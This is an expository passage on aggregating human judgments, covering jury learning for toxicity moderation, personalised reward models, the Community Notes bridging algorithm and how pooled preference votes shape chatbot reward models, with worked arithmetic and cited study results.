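Moderators can also ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose the system predicts 0.6 for members of one group and 1.4 for members of another, and the jury has eight seats for the first group and four for the second. The average is (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.4)/12 ≈ 0.87, so the verdict is that the comment is not toxic. Moving two seats to the second group raises the average to exactly 1, but the search requires an average above 1. Three seats therefore have to move, which leaves five for the first group and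 seven for the second, with an average of about 1.07.

### Accuracy and changed decisions

Gordon and colleagues compared their system with a pooled classifier that uses the same language model but predicts one score per comment for everybody. The table gives the average error in points on the 0–4 scale.

| Whose ratings | Pooled classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | 0.90 | 0.61 |
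| Asian annotators | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black annotators | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Jurors of the kinds that moderators chose | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| The average of ten annotators | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The smaller gap between groups is more useful than the better individual predictions, which are unsurprising from a system that is given each rater's identity. The pooled classifier was much worse for Black annotators than for Asian annotators. The last row uses 550 sets of ten people who had rated the same comment. Jury learning has an advantage there too, since it is given the identities of the ten people whose ratings it predicts.

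The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times. On average, the juries' decisions differed from the pooled classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

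The moderators' choice of jurors probably accounts for only part of the 13.6% of decisions that changed. The two systems also predict differently, so some decisions would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the original annotators. To isolate the effect of jury composition, researchers would need to compare two juries within the same system. The figure also can't show that the new decisions were better, because the annotators disagree about the right answer.

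### What can a contributor read?

In the food system, a volunteer could trace a recommendation from her weights to the final ranking. If she wanted to know whether her model affected the result, a developer could remove her list and recount in seconds.

Jury learning also predicts each person's judgment separately, but the only parts a moderator can follow are who is on the jury and how their votes are combined. A moderator can learn that a comment counted as toxic because eight of twelve jurors would probably have objected, but not why the network predicted that a particular juror would object. The interface shows information that helps a moderator judge whether a prediction is plausible, such as the juror's ratings of similar comments and the network's typical error for that juror, but this doesn't explain how the network made the prediction.

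Gordon and colleagues suggest that this is a new kind of explanation, which accounts for a decision by whose views it reflects rather than by features of the comment. That seems right. Someone whose post is removed may care more about who sat on the jury than about which word led to the removal, and a heat map over words can't show who sat on the jury.

The food donation participants compared two models of themselves and could reject one. The annotators who stand in as jurors had no chance to check the predictions made in their name, because they had only rated comments for an existing dataset. If the network is wrong about one of them, that person is unlikely to find out.

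### Objections

Filling jury seats by race or gender can lead people to treat a group as if it had one opinion. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system models individuals and shows where each juror falls within the range of their group. They also tested a version that was given people's groups but not their identities. Its error was 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the full system and 0.90 for the pooled classifier, so most of the gain came from information about individuals. This is a good answer for the predictions, but the moderator still chooses jurors by group, and in the study could use only gender, race and politics. A moderator who wants jurors with experience of online harassment has to guess which groups have it.

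Twenty ratings may also be too few to predict a person's judgments well. The network fills the gaps with what similar people think, which may erase the views of anyone unusual. The system doesn't allow a group with too few annotators to fill its seats on the jury. Using the median protects a verdict from mistakes about a few jurors, but it helps much less if the network is wrong about most of them in the same direction. Gordon and colleagues recommend checking the error for each group separately, as they did for several, but the check would be imprecise for a group as small as the 54 Hispanic male conservative annotators in their test set.

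Privacy is another problem, because a diverse jury may depend on information such as jurors' sexual orientation, which an attacker could try to recover. Gordon and colleagues largely leave this to future work.

The difficulty in the food project was the time it took. Participants attended four or five sessions for $10 an hour, and 8 of the 23 dropped out. Their models were still used in the vote and averaged 82% accuracy in cross-validation, about the same as the models of people who stayed. A single hour may therefore be enough for a usable model, although people who left early missed the chance to reconsider their views.

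No food pantry clients took part, partly because the non-profit had no contact details for them, and all but one of the participants were white. Shorter sessions wouldn't bring in people who were never asked. Lee and colleagues relied on employees of the recipient organisations to represent clients, and planned to recruit more widely in the next version.

### Reward models with a few personal weights

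Neither method suits a chatbot with millions of users, who won't sit through several sessions and may leave only a few ratings. Since 2025, researchers have proposed reward models that share almost everything between contributors and keep only a few numbers for each person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, define the reward that user u gives to a response y to a prompt x as:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

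The model scores every response on each dimension φ_k, and these scores are the same for all users. The weight w_{u,k} is how much user u cares about dimension k. In LoRe, each user's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose response A scores 2 and 0 on two dimensions, and response B scores 0.5 and 1.5. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's weighted score is 1.6 and B's is 0.7. The difference is 0.9, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 71% chance that this user picks A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the chance is 29%.

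For a new user, the developer keeps the dimensions fixed and learns only the weights, which takes far fewer examples than training a whole reward model. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) estimate the weights from 10 to 20 questions, each chosen because the user's answer is hard to predict. In their test with real people, participants preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the personalised answers suited each individual better or would have appealed more to most people.

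*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives each person a small matrix instead of a list of weights, and adds one matrix that everybody shares. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating weights learned from a few choices as certain.

### Can anyone name the dimensions?

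A few weights per person look much easier to read than a juror's neural network, but each weight applies to a dimension that training doesn't tie to any concept, because training uses only records of who chose which response. The 2026 paper on uncertainty gives conciseness and formality as examples of what a dimension might score. If two dimensions did measure these, the system could show a user the explanation "You care about conciseness four times as much as formality."

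If the weights can take any value, the data don't even determine what the dimensions are. In the example, replace the two dimensions with their sum and their difference. Reply A now scores 2 and 2, and reply B scores 2 and −1. Give the first user weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the rewards are the same as before:

$$A:\; 0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.6, \qquad B:\; 0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.7$$

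Both versions make identical predictions for every user, so no amount of data would be enough to choose between them. But the first dimension gives the two replies different scores in the original version and the same score in the new one. Labelling that dimension "brevity" would therefore have described an accident of the training run. Shenfeld and colleagues note the same ambiguity in their own method, where it also makes training unstable. LoRe's limits on the weights rule out many of these alternatives, including this one, but its dimensions still have no names.

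To study what can be identified, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into an average that everyone shares and a personal deviation from it. The combined effect of the shared weights stays the same however someone rewrites the dimensions, and so does the combined effect of one user's weights, so researchers can try to describe both.

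Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared part with eleven concepts. For each concept, such as fluency, a language model wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in that concept, and the researchers averaged the differences between their embeddings. The shared part matched seven of the concepts only slightly better than chance, with scores between about 0.03 and 0.08 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction.

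The labels were unstable. When a second language model wrote examples for six concepts from the same instructions, agreement between the two versions of a concept averaged only 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, so the two versions pointed in partly opposite directions. A contributor's explanation might therefore depend on which language model the researchers used to define the concepts.

The personal weights may not be worth explaining anyway. On two datasets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own weights predicted their choices about as well as another user's weights did. On Community Alignment, removing every personal deviation left accuracy essentially unchanged (a difference of −0.0007 ± 0.0019). The result was the same for Community Alignment users with at least 200 recorded choices, so a lack of data per person is unlikely to be the whole explanation.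 The method did find personal preferences that the researchers had planted in simulated users with conflicting tastes. Those users' own weights predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a single shared model. The real users may still have had preferences that were weaker, or of a kind that the method couldn't detect.

These results conflict with the figures Bose and colleagues published, in which LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM and an ordinary reward model 62.5%. Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in the released code. It stored the response a user had chosen as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. When they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it starts from. They say the LoRe team confirmed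 in private correspondence that the fault had affected the published figures. The corrected comparison doesn't cover summaries of Reddit posts, where Bose and colleagues reported a smaller advantage for LoRe, 66.5% against 63.7%.

Developers could make each contributor's weights readable by first choosing a list of named features, then scoring responses on those features and learning how much each contributor cares about each one. If the list omits something a contributor cares about, their weights will be wrong, even though they are easy to read.

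## Community Notes: a small public model trained on the ratings of a large crowd

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter, that lets contributors write notes correcting or adding context to other users' posts. Other contributors rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which ones the public sees. Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. The current version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) counts 2,750,917 notes up to June 1, 2026.

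Like the personalised reward models, the algorithm represents each contributor with a few numbers. But it uses these numbers to find notes that people with very different views all consider helpful, instead of giving each person a different result.

*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version that recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. People on one political side could meet that threshold alone if they made up most of a note's raters. The replacement uses *bridging-based ranking*, which favours content that appeals to people who usually disagree.

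### How a note gets its score

The algorithm uses *matrix factorization*. Imagine a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, in which 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. Most cells are empty, because most people rate only a few notes. The model gives every rater and every note two numbers and uses them to predict how rater u will rate note n:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

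The constant μ reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful. The rater term i_u is higher for lenient raters, and the note term i_n is higher for notes that people like more than the rest of the equation predicts. The last term multiplies a rater factor by a note factor, which raises the predicted rating if the two have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ.

Film sites use similar equations to predict what one viewer will like. Wojcik and colleagues instead use the note term alone as the note's score, which is the same for everybody. Training chooses all the numbers together to minimise:

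$$\sum_{u,n} \Big[ (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2) \Big]$$

The first part of the formula is the prediction error, and the rest are penalties on large numbers, which on this reading are added once per rating. The penalty on the note term is five times as large as the one on the factors. Training therefore uses the factors to explain as much as possible and the note term to explain the rest.

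Suppose μ is 0.2, no rater is especially lenient or harsh, and every rater has a factor of +1 or −1. Two notes each get ten helpful ratings. The first note's raters all have a factor of +1, while the second note's raters are split evenly between +1 and −1. Since μ accounts for 0.2 of each rating, the note term and the factor have to account for the other 0.8.

For the first note, either could do it. The note term alone would cost 0.15 × 0.8² ≈ 0.096 per rating, whereas the factor alone would cost 0.03 × 0.8² ≈ 0.019. The cheapest solution is a mixture with five times as much factor as note term:

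$$i_n \approx 0.13, \qquad f_n \approx 0.65$$

For the second note, a positive factor would raise the prediction for five raters and lower it for the other five, so it wouldn't improve the fit. The model therefore fits these ratings with the note term alone, which comes to 0.8/1.15 ≈ 0.70.

In the original system, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 to be "Currently Rated Helpful" and appear publicly. A note that scores −0.08 or below is "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and a note in between has the status "Needs More Ratings". The second note passes. The first scores 0.13 and stays hidden, even though all ten of its raters liked it. If both penalties had been 0.03, it would have scored 0.39, just below the threshold.

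The original algorithm also ran twice. The first run gave notes a provisional status, and the second left out raters whose early ratings matched that status less than 66% of the time and people who had written too many unhelpful notes. This removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. Many contributors therefore had no direct influence on the final scores, unlike in the food project, where the Borda count used every participant's ranking.

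### Twitter's own evaluation

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, ran survey experiments with users who weren't Birdwatch contributors. Everyone saw posts that contributors had annotated. One random group saw only the posts and another also saw the notes. Both groups said whether they agreed with a post's main claim. A third group saw the notes and rated how helpful they were.

The researchers chose between algorithms using a survey from December 2021, with 7,387 respondents and 38 notes. Notes that matrix factorization selected made people 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim, while notes that passed the 84% rule made them 22% less likely. Republicans found the selected notes more helpful than the baseline notes by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3. The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to pick the algorithm.

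The April 2022 survey is a fairer test, with 46 newer notes and 15,935 respondents, although the table of respondents' characteristics covers only 9,108. The notes reduced agreement by about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. About 64% of respondents found the notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. This survey didn't include notes selected by the 84% rule, so the evidence that bridging works better than a supermajority comes from the first survey.

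The result also depends on what the researchers asked. The notes had no significant effect when respondents judged whether a post was accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept the correction but still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. All of these tests measure how people respond to notes, not whether the notes are true. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy.

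### Most notes never appear

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found that 87.9% never received enough votes to leave the "Needs More Ratings" status. Social Media Today's *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* cites a 2025 Bloomberg analysis which found that X displayed fewer than 10% of notes on all subjects. Some of the hidden notes are surely bad, but the article also cites a 2024 finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that X never displayed 74% of the proposed notes the group considered accurate and justified.

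The notes that do appear are often late. In *Beyond the Crowd*, the median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the vote took another 7.2 hours. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) gives a median delay of more than 15 hours before a helpful note appears. After two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims in its sample received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes written later also took longer to be rated helpful and got that rating less often.

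Delays in showing notes matter because posts spread fastest at the start. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) cites a *Nature Communications* study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, which found that notes slow a post's spread once they appear but often come too late for its most viral stage.

The most recent figures are from October 2026, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 189 posts that repeated false claims about the American midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), 13 of them had a note. NewsGuard chose the posts by matching them to its own database of false claims, so they may not represent election posts in general. The figure also doesn't show whether the 13 notes were accurate.

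The equation is partly responsible for the low coverage of political claims. Suppose five raters with a factor of +1 find an accurate note helpful and five with a factor of −1 reject it. With the same numbers as before, the note scores 0.26 and stays hidden, because the equation has no term for accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*.

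The algorithm's mistakes are hard to measure on real notes because people disagree about which notes are good. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated raters and notes, so that they knew which notes were helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful ones. How far this result applies to X depends on how closely the simulated raters resemble real ones.

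### How much of this can a contributor follow?

Community Notes is unusually open. X publishes the code, instructions for running the algorithm and, every day, the notes, ratings and contributor data. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) ran the algorithm and reproduced the official status of 99.8% of notes. An explanation that uses the model's own numbers is faithful to the model.

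The original model was also small by choice. A second factor would have reduced the error on held-out ratings from 0.076 to 0.073, or about 4%, but Wojcik and colleagues kept one factor to avoid overfitting and because more factors would be harder to interpret and reproduce. The more readable model was therefore only slightly less accurate on the pilot's data, though the gap might be larger with today's far larger dataset. The team expected to add factors as the number of contributors grew.

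Like the dimensions of the personalised reward models, the single factor has no built-in meaning, and the model is given no information about politics. To test what the factor corresponds to, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared it with data on political ideology in 13 countries and found that the algorithm captures the main political divisions. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, similarly reports that contributors consistently form clusters with shared political ideologies. Because the model has only one factor, it assigns a single number even to contributors whose views don't line up with the main division.

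Contributors who rate more notes have more influence on what the factor means, just as people who rate more have more influence on other pooled labels. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. These people are more politically polarised than contributors overall and more selective about what they rate.

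Contributors also can't easily tell what their own rating did. Without everyone else's ratings, they can't work out even whether it raised or lowered a note's score. Suppose an eleventh person, with a factor of −1, rates the first invented note. If they find it helpful, its score rises from 0.13 to 0.56 and it passes. If they find it unhelpful, its score still rises, to 0.23, because the model had predicted an even lower rating from someone on that side. One rating would have less effect on a note with more ratings. If a hundred people with a factor of +1 had already called the note helpful, one helpful rating from the other side would raise its score only to about 0.25.

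The score can also change when nobody new rates the note, because ratings of other notes change the raters' factors. And new ratings can remove a note that is already public. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that gained helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The person who wrote the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign caused the loss.

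X tells contributors that the system "doesn't work by majority rules" and that notes need agreement between people who have sometimes disagreed. This is a fair summary of the equation, but a writer can't use it to work out why a particular note failed. The status "Needs More Ratings" can mean that hardly anyone has rated the note, that only one side has, or that the two sides disagree. A writer might also think that more ratings of any kind would help, but in the example, a thousand more "helpful" ratings from the same side would leave the first note at 0.13.

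The evidence on how well contributors understand the algorithm is anecdotal. In a proposed note, a contributor complains that one needs to be "an actual mathematician" to follow it (Birdwatch Archive, 2025). Another contributor understood it well enough to correct X's owner, Elon Musk, in a December 2023 note (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). Musk had claimed that the model gives each user a list of several factors, and the contributor used the public code to point out that it supported only one.

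An anonymous commenter in *What do I think about Twitter X Community Notes* says experts burn out because their accurate notes stay hidden until "an anti-vaxxer" rates them positively. The commenter exaggerates, but shows some understanding of bridging and still objects to it. Better explanations might help confused contributors, but they won't satisfy people who think accuracy should be enough for a note to appear. A useful test would show contributors their own hidden notes and ask which additional ratings would make those notes appear.

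### What X has added

The original equation is still the core of the system, but X has added other models and rules. The table lists the main additions described in the documentation published with the code (X, 2024; X, 2025). Reasons marked "probably" are inferred from what the addition does.

| Addition | Reason | Effect on readability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models for regions where the system is established (Core) and new (Expansion) | To support new groups of contributors and test changes | The equation is the same, but a reader has to know which model decided |
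| Topic models, each trained on notes about one subject | Probably because people divide differently on different subjects | A text classifier picks the topic, so the post's wording can affect which model applies |
| Higher threshold if "Incorrect" tags are surprisingly common among raters who rarely use them | Probably to stop inaccurate notes that both sides like | 0.40 is no longer enough for every note |
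| A second factorization for harassment and abuse | Probably to hold back abusive notes | Adds another set of scores |
| An extra rule for unhelpful notes | To improve the proposed notes that contributors see | Easy to check by counting, given each rater's factor |
| A model that delays some notes | To stop notes appearing briefly and then vanishing | Hard to follow, but it affects only timing |
| A lock on each note's status after two weeks | Probably to keep old decisions stable | The status may no longer match the note's current score |

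The extra rule for unhelpful notes shows that an addition can be easy to understand. It divides raters by the sign of their factor and requires at least three raters on each side. The share who find the note helpful must be at most 40% on each side, and the average of the two shares must be at most 30%. If 25% of one side and 35% of the other find a note helpful, the average is 30% and the note becomes "Not Helpful". Anyone can do this arithmetic, but they still need the model to find out which side each rater is on.

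The delay model is much harder to read. X holds every note for at least 30 minutes and uses logistic regression to predict whether a note that has just qualified as helpful will later lose that status. If the model predicts that it will, X can hold the note for up to 180 minutes to collect more ratings. The model's features describe how bursts of ratings arrive, how raters on each side voted, and how people rated other notes on the same post. The model also combines these features, so its weights are harder to interpret than those of an ordinary logistic regression.

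X limits this model's role by always using matrix factorization for the final decision. This is a sensible way to use a component that few people can follow, but a three-hour delay still matters for a post that is spreading quickly.

X doesn't use its filter for raters in the topic models, because it found that the filter removed too much data from these smaller models. A contributor whose ratings the Core model discards may therefore still influence a note through a topic model.

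X has since announced a test of a "Gaussian Model" that may surface many more helpful notes. It has also introduced a check that compares a note's score with its score among randomly sampled raters, to make coordinated voting harder. A note's outcome can therefore depend on how people came to rate it as well as how they voted.

Outsiders can reproduce almost every Community Notes decision but may struggle to explain one, which is the opposite of the problem with a simple model that a company keeps secret. They also have little control over the rules. According to a 2024 version of the code's public page, X develops the algorithm internally, publishes it when it deploys an update, and accepts ideas for alternative scoring methods only outside the core algorithm. A Community Notes contributor can only rate more notes or try to persuade X, whereas the doctors who edited the pneumonia model could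 change a curve they disagreed with.

### AI writers and human raters

AI systems now write some of the notes, which shifts contributors' work from writing towards rating. *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (Engadget, 2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. When a contributor requests a note, an AI system drafts one, and contributors then rate it or suggest changes. The system reviews their input and decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement.

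X also gives its best-performing AI writers feedback from the ratings to help them improve. *Supernotes* (2024) had proposed using ratings more directly. In its method, a language model writes many candidate notes, and a second model, trained on millions of past ratings, picks those most likely to appeal to a diverse group. In both cases, a rating can affect the wording of later notes as well as the status of the note being rated. Contributors can rerun the public ranking code without their rating to see whether that note's status changes, but they can't use the code to find out how their rating affected what an AI system wrote next.

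## What pooled votes teach a reward model

The Community Notes equation has a term for each rater, which allows it to detect support from both sides. Reward models for chatbots usually have no such terms, so they combine contributors' conflicting judgements into a single score for each reply.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens to the disagreement when votes are pooled. They define *hidden context* as information that affects a choice but is missing from the data, which includes even a lapse of attention. They prove that a reward model fitted to choices with hidden context ranks the options as a Borda count does, the rule that the food donation project deliberately chose.

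### From votes to scores

Take the earlier Borda example, in which three voters in five ranked the options A, B, C and the other two ranked them B, C, A. Suppose now that the options are a chatbot's replies to a question, and that a large group of contributors splits in the same proportions and compares every pair equally often. Then 60% choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and everyone chooses B over C. Adding up each reply's shares gives its Borda score:

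$$A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, \qquad B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, \qquad C: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4$$

B wins again, although most contributors put A first.

The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce all three votes at once. If A scores a little above B, and B far above C, then A must score far above C too, but 40% of contributors choose C over A. Training has to compromise. It settles where the slope of the loss is zero, which for each reply i means:

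$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

Here p_ij is the share of contributors who choose i over j. The left-hand side adds up the shares that the model predicts for reply i, and the right-hand side adds up the real ones. The model can therefore be wrong about every pair as long as each reply's total is right. In the example, the solution is a score of 0 for A, about 0.31 for B and about −1.24 for C:

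| Pair | Contributors who choose the first reply | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for A add up to 1.2 and those for B to 1.4, as in the votes. But the model wrongly predicts that most people will choose B over A.

The next stage of training can magnify a small error like this. In the ideal case, training a chatbot on the scores multiplies the chance of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). If the chatbot was equally likely to give A or B before this training, B becomes about 1.4 times as likely as A when β is 1, and about 21 times as likely when β is 10.

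The proof assumes unlimited votes and a model that can give each reply any score independently of the others. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons per question and have to generalise from one question to the next, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. The mathematics is much older than chatbots, and Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the ranking result again in slightly different notation.

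### Is B the wrong answer?

There is a good case for B, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of contributors rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. The classic criticism is that this rewards blandness, because a distinctive reply that some people love and others dislike will lose to one that nobody minds.

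Like the food project's rankings, these votes don't record how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of the votes are against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

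Better analysis of the votes can't fix this in general. Suppose half of the users gain 3 points from a reply and the other half lose 1, for an average gain of 1. If instead half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is a loss of 1. The votes split 50:50 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that counted strength of feeling would cater to whoever had the most extreme preferences.

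*The Sign Estimator* (2025) reaches a related result under simplifying assumptions about the data. The pooled model weights each person's preferences by the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is the person's chance of picking one of the two replies. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so people who feel strongly count for less than they would in a plain average of everyone's preferences.

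If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply, as careless mistakes might, the model still ranks the replies by their average benefit. Stable differences between people or between the tasks they were doing can make that ranking wrong. In one case that Siththaranjan and colleagues construct, three options have average benefits of 6, 2.8 and 2, and the best option beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. It still comes second in the Borda count, because the second-best option beats the worst by 90% to 10%.

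### What else decides the winner

The result depends on which replies the contributors saw. Without C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. C could be B with clumsier wording, which would explain why everyone prefers B to C. Adding C gives B enough wins to put it ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Halpern and colleagues regard near-duplicates as a particular risk with language models, which often word the same answer in many slightly different ways. The number of versions in the comparisons depends on how the developer sampled the replies, which contributors don't control.

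Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. But a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous vote. *Jackpot!* proposes another rule, the maximal lottery, which would also choose A here. A contributor who wanted to know why the chatbot prefers B would need to know which rule the developer used, and the developer may not have thought of it as a rule.

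Contributors who do know the rule can exploit it. If some of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, each percentage point of contributors who do so moves 0.01 from B's total to C's. Once more than a third of A's supporters do this, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that contributors could also influence the outcome by choosing which comparisons to provide.

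Pooling pairs also hides each person's full ranking. An appendix by Siththaranjan and colleagues uses an example like this one. In the first crowd, half the people rank the replies B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. In the second, half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly in both crowds, so a reward model would treat the crowds identically. But A is everyone's second choice in the first crowd, while in the second, half the people put it first and half put it last.

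Full rankings of three replies would distinguish the two crowds. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) criticises standard methods for relying on two-way comparisons and for assuming that all annotators have the same preferences. Another response is to stop pooling votes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's choices.

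### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one pool

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A model trained on both kinds isn't given the instruction that applied to each comparison, so the instruction is hidden context.

At first the problem hardly appeared, because most questions in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the model could tell from the question which instruction the rater had followed. The researchers therefore had another language model, GPT-3.5, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. The experiment shows what can happen when the model can't infer the hidden context, but it exaggerates the problem in the original dataset. The new labels are also rough, since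 GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters 63% of the time when it followed the same instruction.

The main test used 187 pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into producing harmful material. Each pair had one safe reply and one unsafe reply. The researchers counted how often a reward model gave the unsafe reply the higher score. For pairs of replies to ordinary questions, they also checked how often the model gave the higher score to the reply that human raters found more helpful.

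| Training data and method | Unsafe reply scores higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten categories | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten categories, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

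The model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at recognising a helpful reply. The standard model, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, was fairly good at that, but it favoured the unsafe reply in a quarter of the pairs. An unsafe reply usually does what the user asked, so it gets a lot of credit for helpfulness, and a single score can't show that raters told to judge harmlessness would have rejected it.

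The last four rows use *distributional preference learning*, which predicts a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that reply a beats reply b is:

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the food project. The other version spreads its prediction over ten evenly spaced scores. More data may not make σ smaller, because σ describes disagreement between judgements rather than a shortage of them.

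In the cautious rows, replies are compared by the score that only 1% of their predicted scores fall below. Suppose an unsafe reply's predicted scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safe reply's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The unsafe reply ranks higher by mean. For a normal curve, the bottom 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which is −0.33 for the unsafe reply and 0.07 for the safe one, so the safe reply ranks higher in the cautious rows.

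Predicting a range didn't help by itself. Both versions favoured unsafe replies more often than the standard model until the researchers switched to the cautious comparison. With ten categories, the rate of favouring unsafe replies then fell to 13.4%, about half that of the standard model, while agreement on helpfulness was 2 percentage points lower. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the reward models' scores, so it's unclear how much safer one would become.

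The predicted ranges also give a rough measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within replies}}$$

An r² of 1 would mean that the replies account for all the variation in scores. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The ten-category version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but r² values can only be compared within the same version, since 0.53 describes the mixed data in one and pure harmlessness data in the other.

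A wide range, like the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, doesn't show who disagreed or what they disagreed about. Siththaranjan and colleagues advise developers to read the replies with wide ranges themselves, which is practical only for a small number of replies.

### Turning votes into named features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a three-step method meant to describe automatically what a set of votes rewards. It analyses the votes without looking inside any reward model.

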